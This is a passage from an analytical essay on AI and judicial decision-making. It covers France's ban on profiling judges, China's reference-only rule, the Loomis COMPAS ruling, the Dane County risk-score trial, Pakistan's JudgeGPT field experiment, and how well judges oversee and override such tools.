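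Conferences have partly addressed the complaint about missing rules. In its 2020 call for papers, EMNLP asked authors to discuss any ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Such requirements are probably one reason prediction papers now carry warnings. Reviewers could ask for more, such as a definition of "appropriate" supervision, but they have no power over the people who use these systems, and authors can still post a rejected paper online.

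### France's ban on profiling judges

A statute can bind people who have not signed anything, though the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for research. France's ban arose from a dispute over SupraLegem, a 2016 search tool that labelled court decisions by topic and winner. A union of administrative judges complained to a government inquiry that the site had ranked judges by their decisions on foreigners. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of the tool's two makers, writing as pommedeterresautee, recalls that they built it for tax work and that judges' names did not improve the model.

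*Amendement no 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed the ban, which became part of a justice reform in 2019. The law forbids reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks with the aim or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The sponsors wanted to prevent rankings that present one judge as harsher than another, or as more inclined to rule in favour of women.

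Leins and colleagues describe this law too broadly, as forbidding algorithmic analysis of any judge's decision. A model like that of Chen and colleagues, which does not use judges' identities, would probably be legal in France. The ban therefore protects judges and clerks, but not a defendant whose sentence depends on a bad prediction.

One objection is that judges exercise public power. Even an amendment to limit the use of judges' names, proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, included the concession that a judge cannot invoke privacy to have her name removed from a decision. The judges' unions were divided, and one, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed removing names, arguing that judges should not hide.

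The ban also blocks useful research. Leins and colleagues cite American and Australian studies of whether a defendant's ethnicity or the time of day affects rulings. A French researcher can still look for such patterns across a whole court, but cannot publish figures showing that a named judge refuses nearly every asylum claim, which an asylum seeker's lawyer would badly want to know. But the unions reasonably feared that litigants might shop for lenient judges and that a judge with a few unusual cases might look biased.

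France had a less restrictive option. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the inquiry had recommended transparency, light public control and certification for predictive tools. Certification would have helped the parties more, because someone would have had to test how good the predictions were. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale still contained a warning about private firms that predict decisions and rate judges.

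### China's rule for its own courts

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion allowing AI to assist judges but not to decide in their place, however good the technology becomes. Judges may use the output only for reference, may decline to use it, and remain responsible for the ruling. The court hierarchy is responsible for enforcing the rule, which is aimed more at judges and court administrators than at researchers.

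Valvoda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that automated judges already sentence people in China. Under the opinion, a tool that suggests or checks a prison term can only be a decision aid. This rule would still allow the model that Chen and colleagues built, because a checker in the Review Phase decides nothing and courts may use AI output as a reference when they supervise judges. The opinion also encourages warnings about judgments that deviate from the usual pattern, which is close to what Chen and colleagues had recommended. It came only a year after Tsarapatsanis and Aletras had played down the risk. The warnings are advisory, but judges whose superiors can see them may face consequences for overriding them.

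Chinese courts have since begun using language models. Judges in Shenzhen have had one since 2024 that drafts the reasons for a judgment after the judge has reached a provisional decision. This complies with the rule because a human decides first. But the software then writes reasons to fit that decision, and the judge may no longer have to try writing them herself, which might have changed her mind.

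## Risk scores in American courts, from the Loomis warnings to the Dane County trial

China's rule that judges may use AI output only for reference has an older American counterpart. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided that the score does not determine the sentence. The software behind these scores is much simpler than a language model, but American courts have used it on real defendants for years. Researchers have therefore been able to test whether judges who are free to overrule a tool make better decisions with it.

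### The sentence of Eric Loomis

In early 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting. They believed he had driven the car during the shooting. Loomis said he drove it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

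A corrections officer then wrote a background report for the judge and attached a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by a company then called Northpointe, that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of reoffending. On scales of one to ten, Loomis scored high for the risk of offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending.

The background report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

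Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the COMPAS bar chart does not know whether the comparison group comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge refused the request, saying that COMPAS had only corroborated the other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

### What the Wisconsin court allowed and forbade

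On appeal, Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check the score because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the information used to calculate the score. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, which included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he had the same copy as the judge. A defendant could use such a report to correct a wrong number of arrests, but not to argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

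Loomis also objected that a score derived from groups denied him an individualized sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even with no violent offences. But the court thought extra information helps a judge tailor a sentence, as long as the score is not the deciding factor.

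His remaining argument was about gender. Loomis said COMPAS treats gender as a cause of crime, while the state said it merely compares men with other men. The court held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination, though that claim might have been harder to answer.

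The court upheld the sentence without dissent. It barred judges in future cases from using the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether supervision would work, and to set conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

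Any background report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and give the judge five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
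- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. For Loomis, the alternative to probation was prison, so a judge who relied partly on a high score to conclude that supervision would fail was also relying partly on it to imprison him. The court avoided this problem by finding that the trial judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, though an outsider can hardly tell which a judge has done.

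The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. *Algorithms and sentencing*, an article from the think tank Brookings, describes a Kansas case in which a man named Walls received closely supervised probation and could not see his complete assessment from another risk tool, the LSI-R. An appeal court vacated the sentence because he had no way to challenge the accuracy of the information behind it. The two rulings are compatible, since the Wisconsin court had stressed that Loomis saw the answers in his own report.

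### How much to discount a score

An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* on *State v. Loomis* (2017) raised an objection that applies to most warnings about AI. Encouraging a judge to be sceptical does not tell her how much to discount the score. She reads that some studies have raised questions about minority offenders, but not which studies or how large the disparity is, and she cannot tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

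Even a judge who had read all the studies might not find a correct amount by which to discount a risk score. In an invented example, a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group 50 will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. The tool labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, because 60 per cent of the people who get it in each group reoffend. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent, compared with 8 of 80 in the second, or 10 per cent.

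If the judge discounts the label for the first group, she will underestimate that group's risk, but if she doesn't, harmless people in it remain four times as likely to carry the label. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that it is mathematically impossible for any tool to satisfy every common measure of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate. Somebody has to choose between the measures, and a written caution leaves that choice to each judge.

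The Harvard comment on *State v. Loomis* adds that judges face pressure to use the scores, which some states require. It says judges are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to start a judgment from an available figure, even a weak one. It recommends excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until more studies exist.

The Wisconsin court's experience supports the objection. Justice Shirley Abrahamson recalled that its members repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. If seven judges struggled to understand the tool with written arguments and a hearing, a trial judge with a page of cautions is unlikely to do better. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

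The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion, expecting them to disregard a score that does not fit the defendant, much as corrections staff do. The corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with such an assessment in about one case in ten. Judges must also give reasons independent of the score, which should stop them from sending someone to prison because of the score alone.

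That duty offers some protection, but less than it appears to, because COMPAS depends largely on criminal history. The trial judge cited Loomis's criminal history and supervision record as reasons for prison, then said that the score reinforced them. But his arrests and returns to custody had presumably raised the score, so the judge was in effect counting the same facts twice. Any judge sentencing a repeat offender can find supposedly independent reasons of this kind.

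A judge also cannot easily know whether a sentence would have been the same without the score. The trial judge may have been right that his would have been, but nobody can sentence the same man again without having seen the three bars. Measuring the score's effect on sentences takes hundreds of cases, some of them decided without the tool.

### Whether the tools predict, and whether they beat judges

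Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts what it is supposed to predict, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. They compare these to the phases of drug testing. A tool might predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it.

The existing tools predict moderately well. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One systematic review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another, of sentencing tools, found 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies. The share of correct predictions can mislead, because a tool that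 always predicts good behaviour is usually right where few people reoffend.

These figures depend on what counts as reoffending. Most studies use a new arrest or conviction, but many crimes go unreported, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers work in an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which the court records itself.

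Comparisons with judges give mixed results. The main obstacle is the selective labels problem, which is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose study the review describes, got around much of this problem by using bail cases that courts had assigned at random to strict and lenient judges. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more crime. However, their model was more advanced than the tools most courts use, and the simulation shows only what would happen if judges always followed it.

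### The Dane County trial

Testing whether judges decide better with a tool requires an experiment in a working court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A formula combines the scores with other factors, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

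Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a tool with real judicial decisions, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Staff also calculated the scores for odd-numbered cases but did not give the judge a printout. Prosecutors could not steer a case towards an even number. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family or criminal record.

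The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The printout made almost no difference to the overall rates. The judge allowed signature bonds in 74.8 per cent of cases without it and 74.4 per cent with it. Without the printout, 29.3 per cent of people missed a court date and 28.0 per cent committed a new crime. With it, the figures were 29.7 and 27.3 per cent.

However, the judge did not simply ignore the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw.

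| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge more lenient | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The counts show that judges who received the recommendations followed them 75.5 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70 per cent, but that is how often judges agreed with recommendations they had not seen. The difference of 5.6 percentage points, or one extra agreement in about 18 cases, is a better measure of the tool's influence than either rate, since most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

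The judge agreed more often with both kinds of recommendation when given the printout. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge allowed one in 85 per cent of cases without the printout and 89 per cent with it. These shifts roughly cancelled out in the totals.

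To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared two kinds of error between the groups. Cash bail was a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond was a mistake if the person then missed a court date or committed a crime. Needless cash bail can't be observed directly, because no one sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). But random assignment makes it possible to calculate the difference between the groups, since about the same share of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. Some of those people got one, and the rest got cash bail needlessly. So if the share who got a signature bond and behaved well is one percentage point larger in one group, the share who got cash bail needlessly must be about one point smaller.

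With the printout, 53.1 per cent of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4 per cent without it, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent of cases. These two kinds of error fell together by about 1.7 points. By the same simple method, errors rose by 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 points for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and found no statistically significant change for any of these outcomes.

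With fewer than a thousand cases in each group, the margin of error on these simple differences is about five to seven points either way. The result is good evidence against a large effect, but a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of two or three points. The same judge also handled cases in both groups and may have applied lessons from the printouts to cases without one, which would hide some of the effect. The researchers assumed this did not happen, and limited the analysis to first arrests partly to make the assumption more credible.

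The printout's effect may have differed by gender. The judge allowed signature bonds to 79 per cent of women without the printout and 84 per cent with it, while the share for men fell from 74 to 72 per cent. Imai and colleagues call such evidence suggestive, and only about 400 of the cases involved women. All these figures are interim and cover around 40 per cent of the cases that entered the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises a final report from January 2024, so the results from the 1,891 cases are not the trial's final results.

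The formula never decided alone in the trial, but it made a recommendation for every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate the best and worst results it might have produced by itself. Even in the best case, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white arrestees. Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, they favour the judge even if a needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the formula.

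### When an override helps

The Dane County judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations on the printouts. An invented example shows how overriding can reduce accuracy. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a judge reviews them all and overrides 300. If the tool was wrong in 120 of those, she corrects those errors but replaces a right answer with a wrong one in the other 180. The number of correct decisions falls to 700 + 120 − 180 = 640.

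More generally, if a judge overrides the tool in n cases and the tool was wrong in e of them, the number of correct decisions changes by e − (n − e), or 2e − n. Overriding therefore helps only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. For this judge's 300 overrides to help, the tool had to be wrong in more than 150 of them, and it was wrong in 120.

She was better than chance at spotting the tool's mistakes, but she still made the results worse. The tool is wrong in 30 per cent of all cases, so if she had overridden 300 decisions at random, she would have corrected only 90 errors, and the number of correct decisions would have fallen to 580. She could name 120 people whom she saved from an error, but she would probably never hear about most of the 180 whose correct decisions she replaced with wrong ones.

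The condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. If the tool made only 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a judge who overrode it more than 100 times would lower the accuracy even if she corrected all 50.

The rule may help explain why the Dane County judge did better than the formula. In 162 of the 232 overrides, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation. About 71 per cent of people on signature bonds committed no new crime during the follow-up. People for whom the formula recommends cash bail are presumably riskier, but many of them would also have behaved well, so a judge who releases them has a fair chance of being right.

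### Which judges override well

Some judges choose their overrides better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 bail judges who received cases at random. Some of the judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using further details from case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. These details improved the predictions for the better judges but worsened them for the weaker ones.

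The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which has little to do with misconduct before trial. Both groups had the same power to override the tool. The study covers few judges, but it suggests that a court's institutional oversight should include monitoring how overrides turn out, instead of assuming that discretion will correct the tool.

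In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared outcomes before and after the change, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. The simulation assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. It showed fewer people going to prison and shorter sentences, with slightly more reoffending. In practice, judges often overrode the recommendations, and the score's influence on them shrank over time. Age, marriage and employment were associated with overrides towards leniency, while Black offenders tended to get longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read this last finding as a possible sign of bias in the judges, so overrides can introduce prejudice as well as correct it.

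Laboratory studies remove most of the complications of a courtroom. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict reoffending with or without an algorithm's advice. Participants with the advice predicted better than those without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so their departures from the advice made their predictions worse on balance. The advice reduced the number of black and white defendants wrongly rated as dangerous, but it affected the two groups differently when the risk was high. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the advice.

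The most favourable evidence comes from a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues. After courts adopted risk tools, the odds of imprisonment were 37 per cent lower and the odds of reoffending 15 per cent lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, although the first would lower an imprisonment rate of 50 per cent to 39 per cent. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to doubt the results. A county that adopts a risk tool to jail fewer people may change other policies at the same time, and only random assignment can reliably separate the tool's effect from theirs.

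### What accuracy leaves out

The override rule counts every error as equally bad. Suppose that a court regards one crime by a released person as three times as bad as one needless cash bail. A judge overrides 100 recommendations of cash bail, and 60 of the people she releases behave well. She has corrected 60 errors and made 40, which is a good result under the override rule. But under the court's weighting, she has avoided 60 units of harm and caused 120. She would need 75 of the 100 to behave well to break even. A recommendation that is "wrong" more often than not may therefore reflect a deliberate policy of caution. A judge might have good reasons to reject that policy, but poor prediction by the tool would not be one of them.

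Accuracy also leaves out every purpose of sentencing except preventing crime. A young offender may be more likely to reoffend than an older one but less to blame. If a judge gives him a shorter sentence than his score suggests and he is arrested again, a study that treats her decisions as predictions will record an error, even though she may have judged the risk correctly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar point when it called risk tools a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. Accuracy is easier to defend as the measure of bail decisions, which are mostly about risk, than of sentencing decisions.

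Even an accurate score does not come with reasons. Loomis could demand reasons for the sentence from the trial judge, but he could not demand reasons for the score from Northpointe.

### Automation bias, and how far the results apply to language models

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk tools, and that people should worry less about automation bias in court. The frequent overrides are strong evidence against the crudest version of that worry, that judges approve whatever the software produces. The Virginia data are evidence against the idea that judges inevitably become more compliant over time.

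But an override rate counts only the recommendations a judge rejects, so it does not measure automation bias, which concerns the wrong ones she accepts. A judge can reject too many good recommendations and also accept too many bad ones. The judge in the invented example overrode the tool in 300 cases and still accepted 180 of its 300 errors. In Dane County, the printout made the judge more likely to follow both kinds of recommendation, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that it made the judge better at choosing which ones to override.

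The conditions in Dane County also favoured independent judgment. The judge had a police officer's account and a hearing, and judges had long made this kind of decision without software. Research on automation bias in other fields suggests that workload matters, so a judge with many more cases and no separate source of facts might behave differently. The high-quality studies also cover only a few tools in a few places, nearly all of them American.

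Judges may override language models less often than risk scores. A judge can ignore a score of 8 out of 10 without extra work, because she has to write her own reasons anyway, but if she rejects a model's draft judgment, she has to spend hours writing another. A summary, like the chronology in Maria's case, can also leave out facts she would need to notice a mistake, whereas the PSA printout did not alter or replace the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

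Overrides of a language model are also harder to judge than overrides of a risk score. Courts can observe whether a released defendant returns, but nobody can observe in the same way whether an eviction was reasonable or a set of reasons sound. The calculations used to assess overrides of risk scores therefore apply to language models only where the task has a checkable answer, such as whether a cited case exists.

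Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one language model, the openly available Llama 3, on the Dane County cases. They gave it the same facts that the PSA uses, told it that it was a judge in the county, and asked for a decision with an explanation. It would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, and its overall error rate was higher. The judge did not see the model's answers, so the test cannot show whether a judge would decide better with its help.

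Llama 3 is also far behind current models, and its only input was a list of characteristics. A newer model could also use the police account and the lawyers' arguments, which would remove much of the disadvantage that makes overrides worthwhile. If it then made fewer errors than the PSA, a judge who kept overriding a quarter of its recommendations might do more harm than good. Finding out whether judges would override it that often requires trials of generative assistants themselves, such as the JudgeGPT trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan.

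## JudgeGPT in Pakistan, a trial with 1,559 judges

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that helps Pakistan's trial judges with legal research, summaries and drafting. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts. The researchers built the tool with the judiciary. Judges could ask the language model anything about a live case, whereas the Dane County trial had tested a printed score in a single county.

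Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood explains in *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) that some judges were already using commercial chatbots, which frequently hallucinated case law when asked about Pakistan. Some judges would therefore have used AI even without JudgeGPT.

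### The tool and the three groups

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and uses retrieval-augmented generation, as NyayaRAG does. Its database holds 943 statutes and 128,292 judgments from 1900 to 2024, most of them from easylaw.ai, a service that Pakistani judges commonly use. When a judge asks a question, the software searches the database by keyword, picks the ten best-matching passages and adds them to the question. It also gives the model hidden instructions to cite only cases from the material supplied. Footnotes in the answer link to the source passages.

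A judge can use the footnotes to check what JudgeGPT cites, but the footnotes don't show what it missed. A keyword search can overlook a binding precedent that describes the same problem in different words. The trial's results include no figure for how often the answers were wrong or cited sources that don't exist.

The researchers randomly assigned judges to one of three arrangements, which started at different times.

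| Start | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 487 | Yes | Targeted |
| September 2024 | 492 | Yes | Targeted |
| February 2025 | 218 | Yes | Targeted |
| February 2025 | 180 | Yes | Generic |
| February 2025 | 182 | No | Generic |

Both courses had six lectures. The targeted course taught judges how to use JudgeGPT in their own work and included practice assignments. The generic course covered law and technology, including bias in AI, but gave no instruction on the tool.

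According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and 487 of them were randomly selected to get access immediately. Another 580 judges joined in a later recruitment round, and apparently only they could be assigned to any of the three groups.

### Training as a form of oversight

Two ethics boards approved the study, and all the judges gave informed consent and kept full authority over their decisions. Pakistan's Supreme Court cautioned that judges must verify any references JudgeGPT gives them. The targeted course showed judges examples of helpful and problematic answers and had them practise checking answers against the sources.

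Training takes effect earlier than a review of each output. A judge who has learned not to ask a chatbot vague legal questions will have fewer doubtful answers to catch. A court can also train hundreds of judges at once, which makes training a kind of institutional oversight. But that oversight is incomplete unless someone finds out whether the judges do what they learned. Mehmood and colleagues recorded logins and conversations but do not report how often judges opened the footnotes, which would have been an easy way to measure whether they checked the answers.

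The litigants had less protection than the judges. The paper's ethics appendix acknowledges that worse or more biased decisions could harm them, and says the researchers would address this by measuring the quality of judgments. That could help later litigants, but not someone who had already lost a case because of a bad answer from JudgeGPT. The appendix does not mention asking litigants for consent or telling them that their judge had the tool.

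The trial also lacked an independent tester. The same researchers built and evaluated JudgeGPT, and one of them, Elliott Ash, taught the courses. Justice Mansoor Ali Shah of the Supreme Court advised them on its development. 24NewsHD's *Artificial intelligence can't substitute judge's decision-making* reported that Shah also wrote a judgment describing AI as only an assistant tool and recommending guidelines for its use.

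### What the judges asked for

Forty weeks after getting access, judges who took the targeted course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, or only about five a week. Judges who took the generic course had averaged fewer than 50, so targeted training raised use about fourfold.

The effect on judges' self-reported use of generative AI is less certain. The share who called themselves frequent users was about 13 percentage points higher among judges given JudgeGPT and targeted training than in the control group, where it was 55 per cent. But among the 218 judges who took the targeted course at the same time as the control group took the generic one, the difference was about 8 points, which is within the margin of error.

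About 40 per cent of the average judge's conversations were open legal questions, 17 per cent were requests to improve a text and 15 per cent were requests to write a new one. About a fifth of all prompts asked the model to do a core judicial task, such as assessing the right decision or producing the reasoning. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is probably true of most prompts, but the logs do not show what the judge did with the answer about the brothers.

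Targeted training shifted judges' use of AI towards editing and summaries and away from open legal questions. Editing is a sensible use because a judge who wrote the original can easily see what the model changed. Summaries are riskier because, like the chronology in Maria's case, they don't show what they leave out.

### What the district figures can show

Pakistan publishes how many cases each district closes in a year, but not how many each judge closes, so the researchers compared districts. They defined a district's exposure as the number of its judges who started the targeted course in March 2024, divided by the number working there in 2023. They then asked whether closed cases increased more in 2024 in districts with higher exposure.

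Comparing increases removes permanent differences between districts, such as size, and comparing them within the same year removes any change that added the same amount to every district's total. The estimate was 9,239 extra cases closed a year in a district where every judge had taken the course (an exposure of 1). At the median exposure of about 0.2, that is 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 extra cases a year, which is 6.3 per cent of the 29,200 that an average district closes.

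The randomisation supports this estimate because chance decided which of the first volunteers started early. The researchers also found little difference between high- and low-exposure districts in earlier years, and the result held when they left out any one region. But exposure also depends on how many judges volunteered, which was not random. A district with an energetic chief judge might have more volunteers and also clear its backlog faster for other reasons. The listed controls include the number of judges and vacancies, but not the number of volunteers.

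The size of the effect is also open to doubt. An average district has about 20 judges, so an exposure of 0.2 means about four trained judges. If those four accounted for all 1,848 extra cases, each closed about 460 more than expected in roughly the nine months after the course. The average trained judge sent a little over 200 prompts in a similar period. Two extra closed cases per prompt is hard to believe, even if colleagues picked up some good habits.

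The paper's summary statistics raise another doubt. They list a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for exposure, which is a share of a district's judges and so cannot exceed 1. This may be a harmless mistake in the table, but if the same values went into the calculation, a few districts with impossible figures could have produced much of the result.

In 2024, closed cases rose by 50 per cent nationally and closed criminal cases by 82 per cent, far more than 487 newly trained judges could explain. If whatever caused the surge was stronger in high-exposure districts, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include part of that surge. The registered plan mentions backlogs and disposal rates, but its list of primary outcomes does not include district case counts. The researchers say these records became available only later.

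JudgeGPT may well have helped judges close more cases, but the 6.3 per cent figure for how many more is unreliable. The paper's estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saves $38.50 depends on the same figure.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without targeted training. The trial cannot show this for closed cases, because the court statistics end in December 2024 and the judges who got JudgeGPT with only the generic course started two months later.

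District totals show even less about a single judgment. They do not show which judge closed a case, whether the judge used JudgeGPT for it, or whether the right side won. They count every closed case the same way, whether or not it was decided correctly.

### Whether quality held up

Based on appeals and the text of judgments, Mehmood and colleagues say the increase does not appear to have lowered quality.

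At median exposure, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19.35. The result is weak, and it disappears under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. It covers only appeals within the district courts. Appeals to the High Courts, and reversals, will take years to show up.

Even a solid fall in appeals would be ambiguous, because a mistake appears in these figures only if a litigant notices it and has the money and time to challenge it. If, hypothetically, the trained fifth of a district's judges made ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases than before, and one in ten of the losers appealed, the district's appeal rate would rise by only 0.2 per 1,000, about as much as it actually fell. Better writing could offset that rise, because a loser who reads a clear and confident judgment may decide that an appeal is hopeless.

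The textual evidence comes from judgments that judges submitted through the course. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course, without labels showing which was which. It chose the later one in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for the control group. This result comes from only 259 judges and is of borderline statistical significance.

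The language model's preferences matched those of two Pakistani lawyers nearly as often as the lawyers' matched each other, which makes using a model as the grader less of a concern. The lawyers compared 90 pairs of judgments. They agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time when neither side called a tie, and with each other 73 per cent of the time.

The larger problem is that the lawyers and the model assessed only the judgments, without the evidence or the parties' arguments. They could assess how well a judge presented the facts, but not whether those facts were true. A judgment that said Maria had given no notice of the broken boiler could score highly for clarity and reasoning even if she had. This measure rewards polished text, which JudgeGPT is good at producing.

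Judges in the control group also used AI. A detector classified 15 per cent of the text in their judgments as AI-generated, so the trial compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who could use ordinary chatbots. According to the ethics appendix, access to JudgeGPT without targeted training may lower the quality of judgments. The trial's estimate for judges with such access was an improvement, but it was too uncertain to mean much.

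The Decoder points out that GPT-4 is older than today's reasoning models, which hallucinate less. A new version of JudgeGPT would probably make fewer mistakes, but judges might also check it less carefully. The trial did not measure how well they checked the old version.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Researchers could test oversight directly by giving judges AI outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch. They could take closed cases, have independent experts establish the right answers, and plant mistakes in the AI's output. Some mistakes should be easy to find, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Others should require reading the source documents, such as a summary that leaves out the tenant's texts or a real precedent cited for something it did not decide. The test should use only closed cases, because a planted error missed in a live case could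 lead to someone losing her home.

The researchers should have some judges work on the same files without AI, since people also make mistakes unaided. They should give judges no more time than usual and keep planted errors rare, because a judge who expects an error on every page will check far more carefully than she normally does.

They would also have to count false alarms, because rejecting a correct output adds an error, as with overrides of risk scores. Reviewers who caught 60 of a tool's 100 errors but also rejected 45 correct outputs would reduce the total by only 15 errors.

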